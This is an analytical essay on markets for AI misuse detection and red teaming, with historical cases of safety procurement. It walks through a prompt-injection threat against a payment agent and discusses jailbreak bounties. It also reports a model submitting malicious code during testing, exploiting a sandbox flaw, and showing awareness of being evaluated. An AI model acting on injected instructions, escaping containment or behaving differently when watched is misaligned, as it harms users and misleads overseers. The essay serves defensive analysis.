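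Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026. It received 398,000 appeals and reversed 42,000 bans, so about 11% of appeals succeeded, compared with 3% in the previous six months. Anthropic may have become less accurate in banning accounts or more willing to grant appeals. Neither percentage is the true error rate, because many people never appeal. The bans also cover every kind of violation, including use from unsupported countries.

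Finally, investigators use what they learn to improve the system. At Anthropic they study what a user did and how, identify who was behind it if they can, and use the findings to improve classifiers and policies. Zhang and colleagues report that self-assessment has revealed large-scale misuse that other methods missed, and that Anthropic has used it to improve its other classifiers.

### What safeguards cost to run

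A safeguard requires extra computation, and when it wrongly blocks people, it disrupts their work and loses their goodwill. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma et al., 2025) reports that Anthropic's first system of this kind added 23.7% to the computation needed to run the model and raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points. The refusal figure comes from a sample of 5,000 conversations, so it is based on about 19 extra refusals.

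Cunningham and colleagues tested the successor on live traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in December 2025, recording which requests it would have blocked. It flagged 0.05% of them. At 10 million requests a day, that rate would mean 5,000 refusals, compared with 38,000 at a rate of 0.38%. The successor needed 3.5% as much computation as their version of the older system. If the older system still added about 24% to the cost of running a model, the new one would add less than 1%.

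Much of the saving comes from making the screen almost free. If the careful classifier costs 1 unit per conversation, the screen costs c units, and the screen passes on a share e of the traffic, the average cost is c + e. In an intermediate version, the screen was a language model that cost about a third as much as the careful classifier and passed on about 10% of traffic, for an average cost of 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43. The screen accounted for 77% of that because it ran on every conversation. A probe brings c close to zero. Cunningham and colleagues' probe passed on 5.5% of traffic, for an average cost of about 0.055, roughly an eighth of the earlier figure.

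The cheaper system was also harder to bypass. Red-teamers spent about 1,736 hours on some 198,000 attempts and found one serious gap. They found no single method that drew detailed answers to all eight test questions. But the questions concerned chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, which fewer people have an innocent reason to ask about than cyber security.

For cyber misuse, Alfano and colleagues' probe caught 93.1% of the harmful parts of test sessions, while a language model that checked the text caught 72.7%. With 64 simultaneous users, the probe slowed the main model's output by 0.6%, but it required an additional processor, which the operator also has to pay for.

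The comparison probably makes the probe look somewhat better than it is. Alfano and colleagues used the same labelling method to train and grade it, and the 93.1% excludes any part of a conversation that their chart of questions could not classify. They also replayed earlier attacks on their model and estimated that the probe would cut the success rate from 8.27% to 0.56%, but attackers in a replay cannot change their approach when the probe catches them. Kramár and colleagues found that their own methods did not significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt.

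Wrongful blocks have proved harder to reduce than the computation that misuse detection needs. Anthropic explains in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 that it chose a wide safety margin for cyber security because the model had become more capable, so it will keep blocking some harmless requests. It expects fewer false positives than Fable 5 had at launch, but more blocks than on its less capable Claude Opus 5. The blogger paddo interprets Anthropic's results as showing that the cyber safeguards lowered Fable 5.1's score by about five points on a benchmark of computer tasks unrelated to hacking. This is one interpretation of one benchmark, but refusal rates can miss such a drop because a weaker model may answer without the user noticing.

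Constantin's *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that Anthropic cut the model's biology blocks by about 85% in August 2026, while still barring work in areas such as virology and toxicology. Most of the earlier blocks had presumably stopped ordinary science.

### The forms on sale

Buyers can get misuse detection in five main forms, and each leaves something out.

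| Form | Misuse it can catch | Misuse it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards built into a hosted model | Harmful requests and answers on that model, as they happen | Anything on other models; harm split into innocent-looking requests, unless the provider links them |
| Separate filter | Harmful text passing through the buyer's own application | Signs that appear only in the activations; anything sent by another route |
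| Open-weight safety model | The same text, checked on the buyer's own computers | The same gaps, plus new methods until somebody updates the model |
| Monitoring service | Patterns across one customer's sessions and accounts | Campaigns spread over several customers or vendors |
| Threat intelligence | Known groups and methods, sometimes across several platforms | Most individual cases as they happen; groups nobody has noticed |

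Built-in safeguards usually have no separate price. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model and have the same price, $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards in biology and cyber security. Mythos has fewer restrictions, and an organisation that wants it has to apply and explain how it plans to use the model.

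Developers also train models to refuse harmful requests. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra handles unsafe requests better than its predecessor while refusing fewer harmless ones. Kramár and colleagues add monitors because they think current training is not robust enough by itself.

Buyers have reason to be careful with high block rates for built-in safeguards, because a rate for one known evasion technique is weak evidence of how well the safeguard will block new ones. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reports that when Fable 5 returned in July 2026 after US export controls, its new classifier blocked the technique that had led to those controls in over 99% of cases.

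A separate filter checks text entering or leaving the buyer's application. The buyer can write its own policy, keep the same filter when switching models and act against individual users, whom the model's developer may not be able to identify. Anthropic asks businesses that build on Claude to attach a scrambled user ID to each request so that it can trace violations more precisely. A separate filter for a closed model cannot use a probe, which reads the model's activations, because only whoever runs the model has access to them.

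An open-weight safety model is a filter that runs on the buyer's own computers, so conversations don't have to be sent outside the organisation, but the buyer has to maintain and update the filter. *The Bitter Lesson of Misuse Detection*, a forum post, argues that spotting misuse is a capability, so more powerful general models should detect subtler cases. If that is right, small specialised filters will tend to fall behind, and a seller that wants to keep up may have to rent a strong model from a developer that also offers misuse detection.

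Monitoring services look for patterns over time. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes one that the company designed with more than 100 organisations, including large American banks. Customers can keep the conversations in their own cloud storage, under their encryption keys. Automated systems search a rolling window of these conversations for signs of serious misuse, such as stolen passwords or attempts to develop cyber weapons, and send flags to the customer's reviewers. The service entered public beta in November, as Kovacs reported in *Anthropic Expands Enterprise Safeguards for Detecting AI Misuse* (2026).

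OpenAI divides the information differently. Its *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) previews a system in which the customer receives the full alert and OpenAI receives only the alert's category and severity, which it uses to decide whether to act. Customers who want OpenAI to retain nothing must set up their own storage and meet OpenAI's other technical requirements.

Who receives the flag matters because the buyer doesn't always bear the harm from misuse. A bank has a strong reason to investigate a thief who is using its employees' passwords, but less reason to pursue an employee whose misuse harms only strangers. A criminal company will not report itself. The limited signal OpenAI receives gives it some chance of acting in the last two cases.

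Anthropic charges nothing for its monitoring service, although customers pay their cloud provider for storage. It also gives away a filter for potentially harmful prompts. An independent seller of misuse detection for Claude therefore competes with free products from a company that can also read the model's activations. In the entry condition N × m ≥ F, this competition lowers both N, the number of customers, and m, the margin on each. A procurement rule that only requires misuse detection would do little for the independent seller, because the vendor could comply by using the detection it already gets from the developer. To help the independent seller, the rule would have to require an outside detector or apply to models whose developers offer no detection.

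Threat intelligence is information about who is misusing AI and how. AI developers publish some of it for free. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers seven areas, from cyber operations to biological misuse, with cases such as a network of fake dating apps. Anthropic chose the most notable cases, so the report is more useful for learning about new methods than for estimating how common misuse is. A paid service could add an analysis of which groups threaten a particular buyer.

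None of these products reliably covers models that people download and run themselves. A user can run such a model without a filter or remove one that came with it, and the developer can't see the conversations. Threat investigators may later find stolen data or malicious software that the model helped to produce. Otherwise, only a check at a later step might catch the user, such as a supplier's screening of DNA orders.

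## How red teaming and threat modelling work and what a buyer gets

A company needs to know which kinds of misuse could harm it, or harm other people through it, to choose sensibly among detection products. Threat modelling produces a list of these, and red teaming checks the list against the real system.

### Threat modelling, worked through one case

Suppose a wholesaler gives an AI agent access to its email and bank account. The agent reads suppliers' invoices and pays any for $20,000 or less without asking anyone.

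An analyst would begin with the assets, meaning whatever the company could lose. These include money, the contracts and staff records in the mailbox, and the email address itself, which is useful to a criminal because customers trust messages that come from it.

The threat modeller then lists the actors. A fraudster outside the company can only send email. A dishonest clerk can give the agent orders directly, and a criminal who has taken over a supplier's mailbox can write from an address the company knows. The agent may also do damage without an attacker, for example by paying an invoice twice.

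For each actor, the analyst writes down the steps to harm and the safeguards that already block them. The fraudster's email has to get past the spam filter. The agent has to treat text in the email as an order, an attack called prompt injection, and replace a supplier's bank details with the fraudster's. Then the accounts department has to miss the change until the money has gone. With invented numbers, suppose fraudsters send 400 such emails a year, the filter misses 10%, the agent obeys 5% of those it reads, and the accounts department misses half the changes. The expected loss per year is

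400 × 0.10 × 0.05 × 0.50 × $20,000 = $20,000

The remaining gap is that nobody confirms a change of bank details. If a clerk phoned the supplier before each change, and this stopped 90% of the remaining frauds, the expected loss would fall to $2,000. Switching to a model that acts on half as many malicious emails would save $10,000 a year by itself, but only $1,000 once the phone calls are in place. Safeguards on the same attack path partly replace each other, so a company that buys them one at a time can easily pay for a second that adds very little protection.

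The same arithmetic helps to set priorities for testing. The 5% is a guess, but if the true figure were 20%, the expected loss would be $80,000 without the phone calls and only $8,000 with them, so it makes little sense to pay a red team $30,000 to measure it. Testing for email leaks is a better use of the money. A similar trick could make the agent forward confidential contracts, no clerk or payment limit would prevent it, and one leak might cost $500,000.

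The threat model should therefore come before the other purchases. A detector that looks for users seeking help with weapons or hacking would do little for the wholesaler, since no user asks for anything harmful. The cheapest fix may be one that no safety firm sells, such as removing the agent's ability to edit bank details. A firm that sells both threat models and red teaming has some reason to overlook such a fix.

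### What the public frameworks add

An analyst who starts from a blank page will forget things, and the public frameworks are mainly a defence against forgetting. STRIDE, which Microsoft engineers devised in the late 1990s, is a list of six kinds of threat to look for in each part of a system. In the wholesaler's case they would be:

- **Spoofing:** an email pretends to come from a supplier.
- **Tampering:** someone changes an account number.
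- **Repudiation:** the company cannot prove who ordered a payment.
- **Information disclosure:** a contract leaks.
- **Denial of service:** a flood of invoices stops the agent from working.
- **Elevation of privilege:** a stranger gains the power to make payments by sending an email.

STRIDE predates language models and gives little help in judging how often an agent will mistake text for an instruction. MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, fills some of that gap with ATLAS, a public database of techniques attackers use against AI systems, with countermeasures and case studies. MITRE ATLAS's *Updates* (2025) lists 66 techniques and 33 case studies in the database as of September 2025. ATLAS now grades the evidence for each technique. "Feasible", for example, means the technique has worked in a research setting, so an analyst can rank it below one that criminals already use.

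*MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) reports that a project with companies such as JPMorganChase and Microsoft contributed more than 45 techniques and sub-techniques to ATLAS, which now has monthly releases. MITRE (2026) also used ATLAS to map attacks on OpenClaw, an open-source agent, and found "chokepoint" techniques that attackers rely on. In the wholesaler's case, changing the bank details is a chokepoint, because a fraudster can keep rewording the email but still has to redirect the money.

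OWASP, a non-profit community for software security, publishes top-ten lists of risks. Its older list, for applications built on language models, includes prompt injection. In its newer list, for agents, OWASP (2025) highlights hijacked behaviour, misuse of tools and abuse of the agent's identity and privileges. The newer list also includes the exploitation of human trust, which felipepenha describes in personal notes on the list as deceiving operators into approving risky actions. The wholesaler's phone call is vulnerable to this if the clerk gets the supplier's number from the agent.

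All these frameworks are free, so a buyer who pays for a threat model is paying for someone to study the buyer's own system, and a generic report is worth very little.

### Whose losses the model counts

The wholesaler's threat model covers the wholesaler's losses. If a fraudster uses the agent to send customers fake invoices, the customers lose most of the money, so an analyst working for the wholesaler may give the problem a low priority.

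When developers model the threat of catastrophic misuse, they start with harm to the public and consider what kind of person could cause it only with an AI model's help. Anthropic uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the first, CB-1, if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. It reaches the second, CB-2, if it could replace the experts whose scarcity limits the development of new weapons. For cyber attacks, a Tier 1 model gives useful help with known techniques but still requires people to carry out a large operation, while a Tier 2 model can run one alone and invent new methods. Anthropic placed Claude Mythos 5.1, its September 2026 model, at CB-1 and Tier 1.

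These thresholds don't include a yearly loss figure, because such attacks are too rare for anyone to estimate their frequency, as the wholesaler could for the attacks it faces. They also mean the developer needs biologists and people who can attack its classifiers, whereas the wholesaler needs someone to attack its email agent. Both approaches can leave out ordinary fraud against strangers, even though developers' usage policies forbid it.

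Brundage and colleagues found that neither developers nor their outside evaluators usually publish substantive threat models, and that there is little outside work on whether safeguards are sufficient against a clearly defined threat. Without a stated threat, a reader of a test report cannot tell whether the testers were imitating a casual user or a well-funded criminal group.

### Red teaming from scope to retest

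Much of red teaming's procedure comes from penetration testing, which has had published standards for years. The buyer and the testers first agree on the scope, meaning which system and version to test and for which harms. The wholesaler would include the agent and its email tools but exclude the bank's computers, which it has no right to let anyone attack.

They also agree on access, for which Brundage and colleagues distinguish four levels.

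- **Black-box** testers can only send inputs and read outputs.
- **Grey-box** testers also see some of what happens in between, such as the model's written reasoning.
- **White-box** testers can examine the whole model, including its weights.
- **Outside-the-box** access covers other material, such as training data, source code, logs and versions of the model without safeguards.

Showing the testers the instructions and logs of the wholesaler's agent saves them days of guessing. A real fraudster could only email the agent, but may have months to spare.

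Rules of engagement set out what the testers may do, when they must stop and who to call if something breaks. The wholesaler's testers would use a dummy supplier and an account with little money in it. When the system under test is a capable agent, the rules have to restrain the agent as well as the testers. In a 2026 test by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project. According to eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*, a human rejected the code and investigators found no real-world harm, but Anthropic paused some outside cyber evaluations and tightened containment. An outside tester later saw Mythos 5.1 exploit a flaw in its sandbox, the sealed-off environment for the test, and read files outside it. Anthropic rated the incident low severity.

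The attack usually combines people and software. Automated tools can try thousands of variations on known attacks, such as disguising a request, spreading it over several messages or hiding instructions in a document. People are often better at finding new kinds of attack and at combining weaknesses that look harmless separately. Developers can also use automated attacks to improve their defences. Anthropic, for example, trains its cyber classifiers partly on attacks from its own automated red teamers.

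Testers give each fault a severity grade based on how much harm it could do and how easily someone could exploit it. A trick that makes an AI agent forward one email after 500 attempts deserves a lower grade than one that opens the whole mailbox on the first try. For each fault, the report should give the grade, the steps to reproduce it and a suggested repair.

After the vendor repairs a fault, the testers attack again with variations, because a vendor can block the exact wording in the report without fixing the weakness. If the contract doesn't include this retest, the buyer has to take the vendor's word that the fault is gone.

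### Applications, safeguards and capabilities

Sellers use "red teaming" for tests that measure different things. One kind, application testing, checks whether an attacker can make a particular deployed system cause harm. The result applies only to that system, because the same model may be safe when connected to different tools.

Safeguard testing shows how hard it is to get a forbidden answer out of a model. FAR.AI, Gray Swan and Haize Labs are among the firms that specialise in this. Anthropic concluded from internal and outside tests that it was extremely difficult, but not impossible, to get past the cyber safeguards on Claude Fable 5.1, the public version of Mythos 5.1.

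Brundage and colleagues point out that such tests seldom cover someone who splits a harmful task over several accounts. Testers checking for this cannot have special treatment, because the aim is to see whether the provider notices them. They also have to break the provider's terms of use, so they need its promise not to take legal action.

Testers measure dangerous capabilities with the safeguards switched off, to find out what the model could do for someone who had got past them. Anthropic measured Mythos 5.1's cyber skills this way. It gave no separate cyber results for Fable 5.1, because that version's safeguards pass cyber requests to the older Claude Opus 4.8, so its cyber performance is nearly the same as the older model's.

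Capability tests in biology can take days of experts' time. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, quotes one from Anthropic's November system card. Thirteen of the 16 participants in a task on viruses that infect bacteria said they could not have finished within 16 hours without Claude Mythos 5.2, but no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. The feasibility scores are probably more informative, because the claim about time is the participants' own guess. Mowshowitz agrees with Anthropic that the model falls short of CB-2, but doubts that this method would catch a sudden jump in capability in advance.

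### What a report can support

| What the buyer receives | What it supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Threat model | Which tests and safeguards to buy first | Attacks nobody thought of; errors in guessed numbers |
| Reproducible fault | The system has this fault | How many others it has |
| Success rate of known attacks | Comparing versions or vendors on the same attacks | New attacks |
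| Capability score | The model can do at least this much | What more skilled testers could get from it |
| Report of no serious faults | These testers found nothing with this access and time | Whether better testers would have |
| Retest | The repair stops the attacks that the testers tried | Other ways to exploit the same weakness |

A fault that other people can reproduce is firm evidence, however poor the testers were. A clean report depends on their effort, access and skill. If each of n independent tests has a chance p of exposing a fault, the chance that they all miss it is

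(1 − p)ⁿ

If each test has a 10% chance of exposing a fault, the chance that 20 tests all miss it is 0.9²⁰, or about 12%. It takes 29 tests to get that chance below 5%. If each test has only a 1% chance of exposing a subtler fault, 20 tests would miss it 82% of the time.

Real tests are seldom independent. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the team's methods cannot find the fault at all, and that otherwise each test has a 20% chance of finding it. The average is still 10% per test, but there is now a 51% chance that all 20 tests miss the fault. A second team with different methods might help, but more tests of the same sort hardly would, because they cannot bring the chance of missing it below 50%.

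A buyer who began by thinking there was an even chance of a serious fault should lower that estimate to about 11% after 20 clean independent tests. In the second case, the estimate should fall only to about 34%, even though the two reports could look exactly the same.

A further weakness of behavioural tests is that the model may recognise it is being tested. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, discusses Anthropic's own figures. In 43% of audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, readings from inside the model linked its awareness of being tested to a choice it made, compared with 35% for Mythos 5.1. cheema complains that the system card gives little or no estimate of how this awareness changed the model's behaviour. If it made the model more careful, the audit results are too favourable.

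### Who tests frontier models, and on what terms

Only a few organisations test frontier models using non-public access. In their survey of practice at the end of 2025, Brundage and colleagues list private evaluators such as METR, Apollo Research, SecureBio and Irregular, and public ones such as AISI and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. They estimate that the specialised non-profits and government institutes employ only a few hundred people full-time on frontier AI.

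Most evaluators in the survey had the same access as an ordinary user. Those with early access usually had it for a few weeks at most, and often for days. Some could send very few requests, or found that the developer had updated the model midway and invalidated their earlier results. Developers negotiated each contract separately and kept the terms confidential. OpenAI and Anthropic had continuing relationships with outside evaluators, while Meta, Mistral and xAI were less consistent. Google DeepMind often mentioned outside testers but did not name them.

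Testers have since been given deeper access in some cases. Before releasing Mythos 5.1, Anthropic gave METR ten working days of access with the model's reasoning visible. It also supplied scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with a member of staff. METR relied mainly on this information and ran a few tests itself. It concluded that the model probably could not fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks, but said it had not set out to verify whether the model met any of Anthropic's thresholds. A customer who learned only that METR had tested the model might overestimate what the testing covered.

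METR has also had less common kinds of access. It says one of its staff spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's internal systems for monitoring agents and found several new vulnerabilities. For a 2026 assessment, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR test internal models and review non-public evidence. According to Backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*, the companies could approve which non-public evidence METR disclosed but had no editorial control.

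Outside reviewers working on such terms sometimes disagree with the developer. Anthropic argued in February 2026 that the catastrophic risk from its models automating research was very low. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) originally concluded that Anthropic's report did not adequately support this.

Developers are unlikely to give this access to a firm that might leak. METR's *How We Protect Confidential Information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality. At the strictest level, only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, and they refer to it by a codename. A new testing firm would need similar arrangements before it earned anything, which adds to the fixed cost F in the entry condition.

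Government testers can lose access for political reasons. *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) reported in September that Anthropic had declined to submit its latest model to AISI. The same month, the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to hold new models back from British testers until US officials had checked them. *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release* (Stan, 2026) reports that Britain regained its access in October, but that its AI minister would not promise that the arrangement was permanent. Anthropic's November system card has a section on AISI's tests. A procurement rule requiring tests by AISI would have left vendors unable to comply for part of the autumn.

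### What testing costs

Few prices are public because most contracts are confidential. The best-known testers of frontier models do not depend on fees. Donations fund METR, and developers give it access and tokens. When Brundage and colleagues wrote, AISI had £66 million a year in public money and over 100 technical staff. A private firm that wants to sell similar tests to frontier developers has to compete with both.

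Bug bounties, which are rewards for reporting faults, are an exception. In 2025 Anthropic and OpenAI each offered up to $25,000 for a universal jailbreak, a single method that gets past a model's safeguards on a whole set of forbidden questions. Red-teamers took about 1,736 hours to find the one serious gap in Anthropic's newer classifiers. A $25,000 reward for that work would work out at about $14 an hour, with no payment for people who found nothing, so a bounty is a poor way to keep a skilled team employed. But it can attract many people with different methods, which is useful when one team's tests share a blind spot.

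Public tenders can support steadier work. In 2025 the European Commission's AI Office offered about €9 million in six lots for outside help modelling and evaluating the risks of general-purpose AI.

For an ordinary application, a buyer can estimate the price from the number of working days. At a hypothetical rate of $1,500 per person per day, the wholesaler's $30,000 would pay for 20 days of work. Two testers could attack the agent for eight days each, leaving four days for the report and the retest.

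Procurement may be able to enlarge the market for application testing more easily than the market for testing frontier safeguards. Each deployed agent is a possible sale, because the wholesaler's results are of little use to a company with different tools, whereas only a handful of developers need frontier safeguards tested. Conventional penetration testing firms also have customers and procedures already, so they could add AI work for less than it would cost to start a new firm.

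## Have procurement rules created safety markets before?

Governments have used purchasing rules for cars, buildings, software and DNA to try to change what everyone else buys. When a product spreads after such a rule, the rule may be the cause, but so may a general law or ordinary demand. Even a rule that puts better equipment in every car does not necessarily bring independent safety firms any customers.

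The usual hope is that a supplier will find it easier to improve its whole product than to make a special version for the government. If it sells one version to everyone, it should add a safety feature when

s × m ≥ c

Here s is the government's share of the units sold, m is the supplier's profit on each unit the government buys, and c is the extra cost per unit that the supplier cannot recover through higher prices. If the government buys 10% of the units and the supplier makes a $200 profit on each of them, the supplier should accept an unrecovered cost of up to $20 on every unit it sells, because losing the government's business would cost it more.

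### Cars in the 1960s

In August 1964 Congress barred federal agencies from buying passenger vehicles without the safety devices that GSA, the government's purchasing agency, prescribed. The law, *Public Law 88-515* (U.S. Congress, 1964), gave GSA a year to publish standards, which would apply a year and 90 days later. GSA published 17 standards in June 1965 for the 1967 models. By October 1966 the list had grown to 26 features, according to a British minister's answer in Hansard (1966).

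Manufacturers made changes before the deadline, and made them to cars sold to the public as well as to the government. Lewis (1965) reported in *Report From the Editor* that Chrysler would make rear seat belts standard that April, with Ford and American Motors to follow on their 1966 models. General Motors then made six optional features, including padded dashboards, standard on all its 1966 cars. Time's *Steps Toward Safety* attributed this to pressure from Congress. Almost all 1967 models had dual brakes and collapsible steering columns as standard, as Time's *The Safety Lines* reported, although the general safety law that Congress passed in 1966 would not apply until the 1968 models.

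So private buyers got many of these features before any federal law entitled them to. But the government's purchases were probably too small to explain this. *Government's Costly Requirements for Its Own Cars Hindering Sales* (Walberg 1968) describes a federal order for 3,177 sedans, when Americans were buying about 9.3 million cars a year. Twenty such orders would have given the government about 0.7% of the market. Dealers paid a little over $1,900 for an intermediate-sized car. Even if all of that had been profit, federal sales would have justified absorbing only about $13 in costs on each car sold nationwide. GAO, which audits the government for Congress, put the cost of the 1966 safety features at about $40 a car.

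Customers paid for some of the safety equipment through higher prices. Lewis, for example, expected rear belts to add $15 to $23. But manufacturers generally believed that the public would not pay for safer design, according to *An Analysis of Industry Responses to Federal Regulations in Safety Requirements* (Bunch and Kubacki, 1978), a study for the US transport department. A likelier explanation than customer demand is that manufacturers expected Congress to regulate all cars if they did nothing, and GSA's list showed them what those regulations would require. In Automotive Fleet's *Looking Ahead to Safety Action*, one trade editor predicted that GSA's requirements would tend to become the minimum for everyone and a basis for legislation.

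The editor was right about the legislation. Carter (1972) explained in *FMVSS Interpretation* that the 1966 law told regulators to base their first standards on existing ones as far as possible. Bunch and Kubacki list 22 initial passenger-car standards, 16 of which came wholly or partly from GSA's. Manufacturers objected seriously to very few of them, partly because most of the equipment was already in their cars. Bunch and Kubacki got this account of the industry's attitude from a consultant who had spent years monitoring safety standards for the manufacturers' association, so he knew the subject well but was hardly neutral.

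The cars did become safer. In 1976 GAO compared accidents in North Carolina and New York by model year and found 15% to 25% fewer deaths and serious injuries in 1966–68 cars than in older ones. Cars from 1969 and 1970 had 25% to 30% fewer, and the next three model years brought little further improvement. GAO estimated that the changes up to 1970 had saved about 28,000 lives by 1974, though it called this figure an approximation.

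The purchasing rule does not account for all of this. The general law covered the 1968 and later models, and by the 1966 model year about 30 states had followed Illinois in requiring front seat belts in new cars. Drivers who wore belts were less than half as likely to be killed or seriously injured. GAO grouped the 1966, 1967 and 1968 models together, so its figures do not isolate the one model year in which GSA's standards applied and the general law did not.

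It is also unclear whether the rule helped independent safety firms. By the time regulators considered the general standard for steering columns, manufacturers had already spent more than eight years on the research, mainly at General Motors' steering division. AI developers could likewise respond to a purchasing rule by doing the safety work in-house.

### The government's airbag orders

In the 1980s the federal government ordered cars with airbags before most manufacturers were selling them. GSA and the road safety agency, NHTSA, bought 5,000 Ford Tempos with driver airbags for the 1985 model year. GSA later bought 1,500 more in a contract worth $12 million according to the Los Angeles Times' *Government to Buy Cars Equipped With Air Bags*. The Defense Department bought 300, and NHTSA also paid to fit airbags to 539 state police cars.

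These purchases produced useful evidence. In *Crash Experience of Government Sponsored Air Bag Vehicles Through March 31, 1989*, Roberts (1989) counted 167 crashes in which the airbags inflated, with no severe or critical injuries. Two airbags went off in parked cars, which led to design changes. Roberts did not compare the cars with similar ones that lacked airbags, so the record is better evidence of the airbags' reliability than of how many injuries they prevented.

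*Supplemental Driver Airbag System*, a paper by Ford engineers, describes how Ford also offered the airbag to commercial fleets, which suggests there was some market beyond the government. But in July 1984 the Transportation Secretary, Elizabeth Dole, ordered that all new cars have driver airbags or automatic seat belts by 1989 (Automotive Fleet, *An Estimated 15,000 Saved by Airbags in Last 20 Years*, 2004). Chrysler made airbags standard on six car lines in 1988, close to that deadline. The order explains the spread of airbags better than the 6,800 government cars do, although those cars probably made the order easier to defend.

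A small purchase can therefore be worth making for the data it produces. If an agency ran an unproven misuse detector for two years and published how often it worked, the results could help the seller win private customers, even if the agency paid very little.

### Green buildings in California

The best causal evidence comes from construction. LEED is a certificate for environmentally friendly buildings that the non-profit US Green Building Council introduced in 1998. Buildings earn points for measures such as installing bicycle racks or cleaning up a polluted site, and more points bring a higher grade. Architects, engineers and contractors can become LEED Accredited Professionals by passing an exam.

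During the 2000s, many cities required new municipal buildings to meet an environmental standard, and about 90% of these rules named LEED. The rules did not apply to private developers. In *Government Green Procurement Spillovers*, Simcoe and Toffel (2014) used data on 735 Californian cities from 2001 to 2008 to study whether private developers also built more green buildings in the cities with these rules.

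The cities that adopted the rules were larger, richer and greener to begin with, so a simple comparison with other cities would mislead. Simcoe and Toffel therefore matched 26 of them with 180 other cities that had a similar size and a similar share of Toyota Priuses among their cars. They used the Prius share as a sign of environmental taste. After matching, the two groups no longer differed significantly in income, education, past votes on environmental measures or new construction. Simcoe and Toffel had to leave out the four largest cities because California had no comparable ones.

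Each year that a city had the rule added about 2.1 private LEED registrations, compared with an average total of 7.4 over the whole period. It added only about 0.56 government registrations, or nearly four extra private registrations for each extra government one. Each year of the rule also added about 9.2 accredited professionals, although this result was significant only at the 10% level.

Simcoe and Toffel also looked at 80 cities that had no rule but bordered a city that did. Private registrations rose there too, by about 0.15 a year, and accredited professionals by 0.7. These effects are small, but the neighbouring cities had different officials, which makes it less likely that the main result came from officials quietly favouring green projects when they issued permits.

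Comparing each city with its own past gives weaker evidence. The increase in the cities with rules was no longer statistically significant, while the increase in neighbouring cities was significant. The number of accredited professionals in those neighbouring cities had also begun to grow faster before the rules took effect. Architects may have heard that a rule was coming, or something else may have been encouraging green building in the region.

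Simcoe and Toffel did not find the patterns expected if private developers copied the government because the rules raised awareness of LEED or lowered existing suppliers' prices. If awareness were the reason, the rules should have had a larger effect in greener cities, where more people were ready to want LEED. If prices were the reason, the effect should have been larger in small markets, which had less competition.

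Simcoe and Toffel favour a third explanation, that developers did not want to attempt a green building until local architects knew how, and architects did not want to learn until developers asked for one. The city's order gave the architects a reason to start. To test this, Simcoe and Toffel checked whether more experts led to more green buildings, and vice versa. For the first effect, they used rules in cities 25 to 50 miles away, which should affect local developers only by increasing the supply of experts. Both effects were positive, as the explanation requires, though that does not prove it.

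This is encouraging for red teaming, which also depends on skilled people who may not train until they see customers. But developers had a financial reason to want LEED. Studies found rents were 3% to 5% higher in certified buildings, while the additional design and paperwork cost about $30,000 for a typical project. The extra rent on a building that earned $1 million annually could cover that in a year, although green materials might cost more. Government also pays for about a quarter of maintenance and repair construction. Simcoe and Toffel warn against expecting the same result where the government buys little or where buyers gain few direct benefits.

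### Two cyber security schemes

Cyber Essentials is a British certificate showing that an organisation has five basic security controls in place. The government launched it in 2014 and requires it of suppliers for some contracts, mostly those involving personal or sensitive information. The higher level, Cyber Essentials Plus, adds a technical test by an assessor.

The number of certificates has grown steadily. The UK government's *Cyber Essentials scheme process evaluation* found that certifiers issued fewer than 500 in January 2017 and just under 3,500 in January 2023. CyberSmart's *Cyber Essentials statistics*, a security vendor's analysis of government data, counts 46,245 in the year to June 2026, about a third of which were followed by Plus certification. Organisations must renew every year, so certifiers get repeat business.

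The rule had supported a certification trade, but after ten years most organisations still had no certificate. The Record's *Trickle-down cyber economics* reported that just over 31,000 of the more than 5 million eligible organisations held one in February 2024. That is about 0.6%, although the 5 million include many one-person businesses with little to protect.

The UK government's evidence that the certificate works is an insurance figure. In *Cyber Essentials 10 years on*, a minister said that certified organisations were 92% less likely to claim on their insurance. Some of this difference is probably due to the kind of organisation that applies. If careful firms made a tenth as many claims as careless ones, and only careful firms got certified, certified firms would make about 90% fewer claims even if the certificate did nothing. A certificate that identifies careful customers may still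 be useful to insurers for setting premiums, but a government that wants to prevent attacks should care whether certification itself reduces them.

No comparison like Simcoe and Toffel's Californian study separates the effect of government contracts from the effects of insurers, private customers and publicity. The growth is consistent with procurement having helped, but it is much weaker evidence than their study.

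The US government tried a lighter requirement for software. In September 2022 the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) told agencies to obtain signed attestations from software producers that they followed certain secure development practices. The standard form was ready only in March 2024, according to MeriTalk's *OMB Rescinds Biden-Era Software Security Requirements*, and OMB withdrew the requirement in January 2026. Mayer Brown's *OMB Rescinds Biden-Era Software Security Memoranda* (2026) quotes OMB's complaint about "unproven and burdensome software accounting processes". OMB also said the policy had neglected insecure hardware.

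The burden may not have been the main problem. Lipner says in *Changing the Landscape for Software Security Attestation* that the attestation was not especially burdensome, because any company with a mature security programme would almost certainly meet the requirements already. He was writing for SAFECode, an industry body that might be expected to welcome the withdrawal. If mature companies already met the requirements, the rule gave them little reason to buy anything new. A careless company could sign as well, and neither kind of company needed an outside tester to do so.

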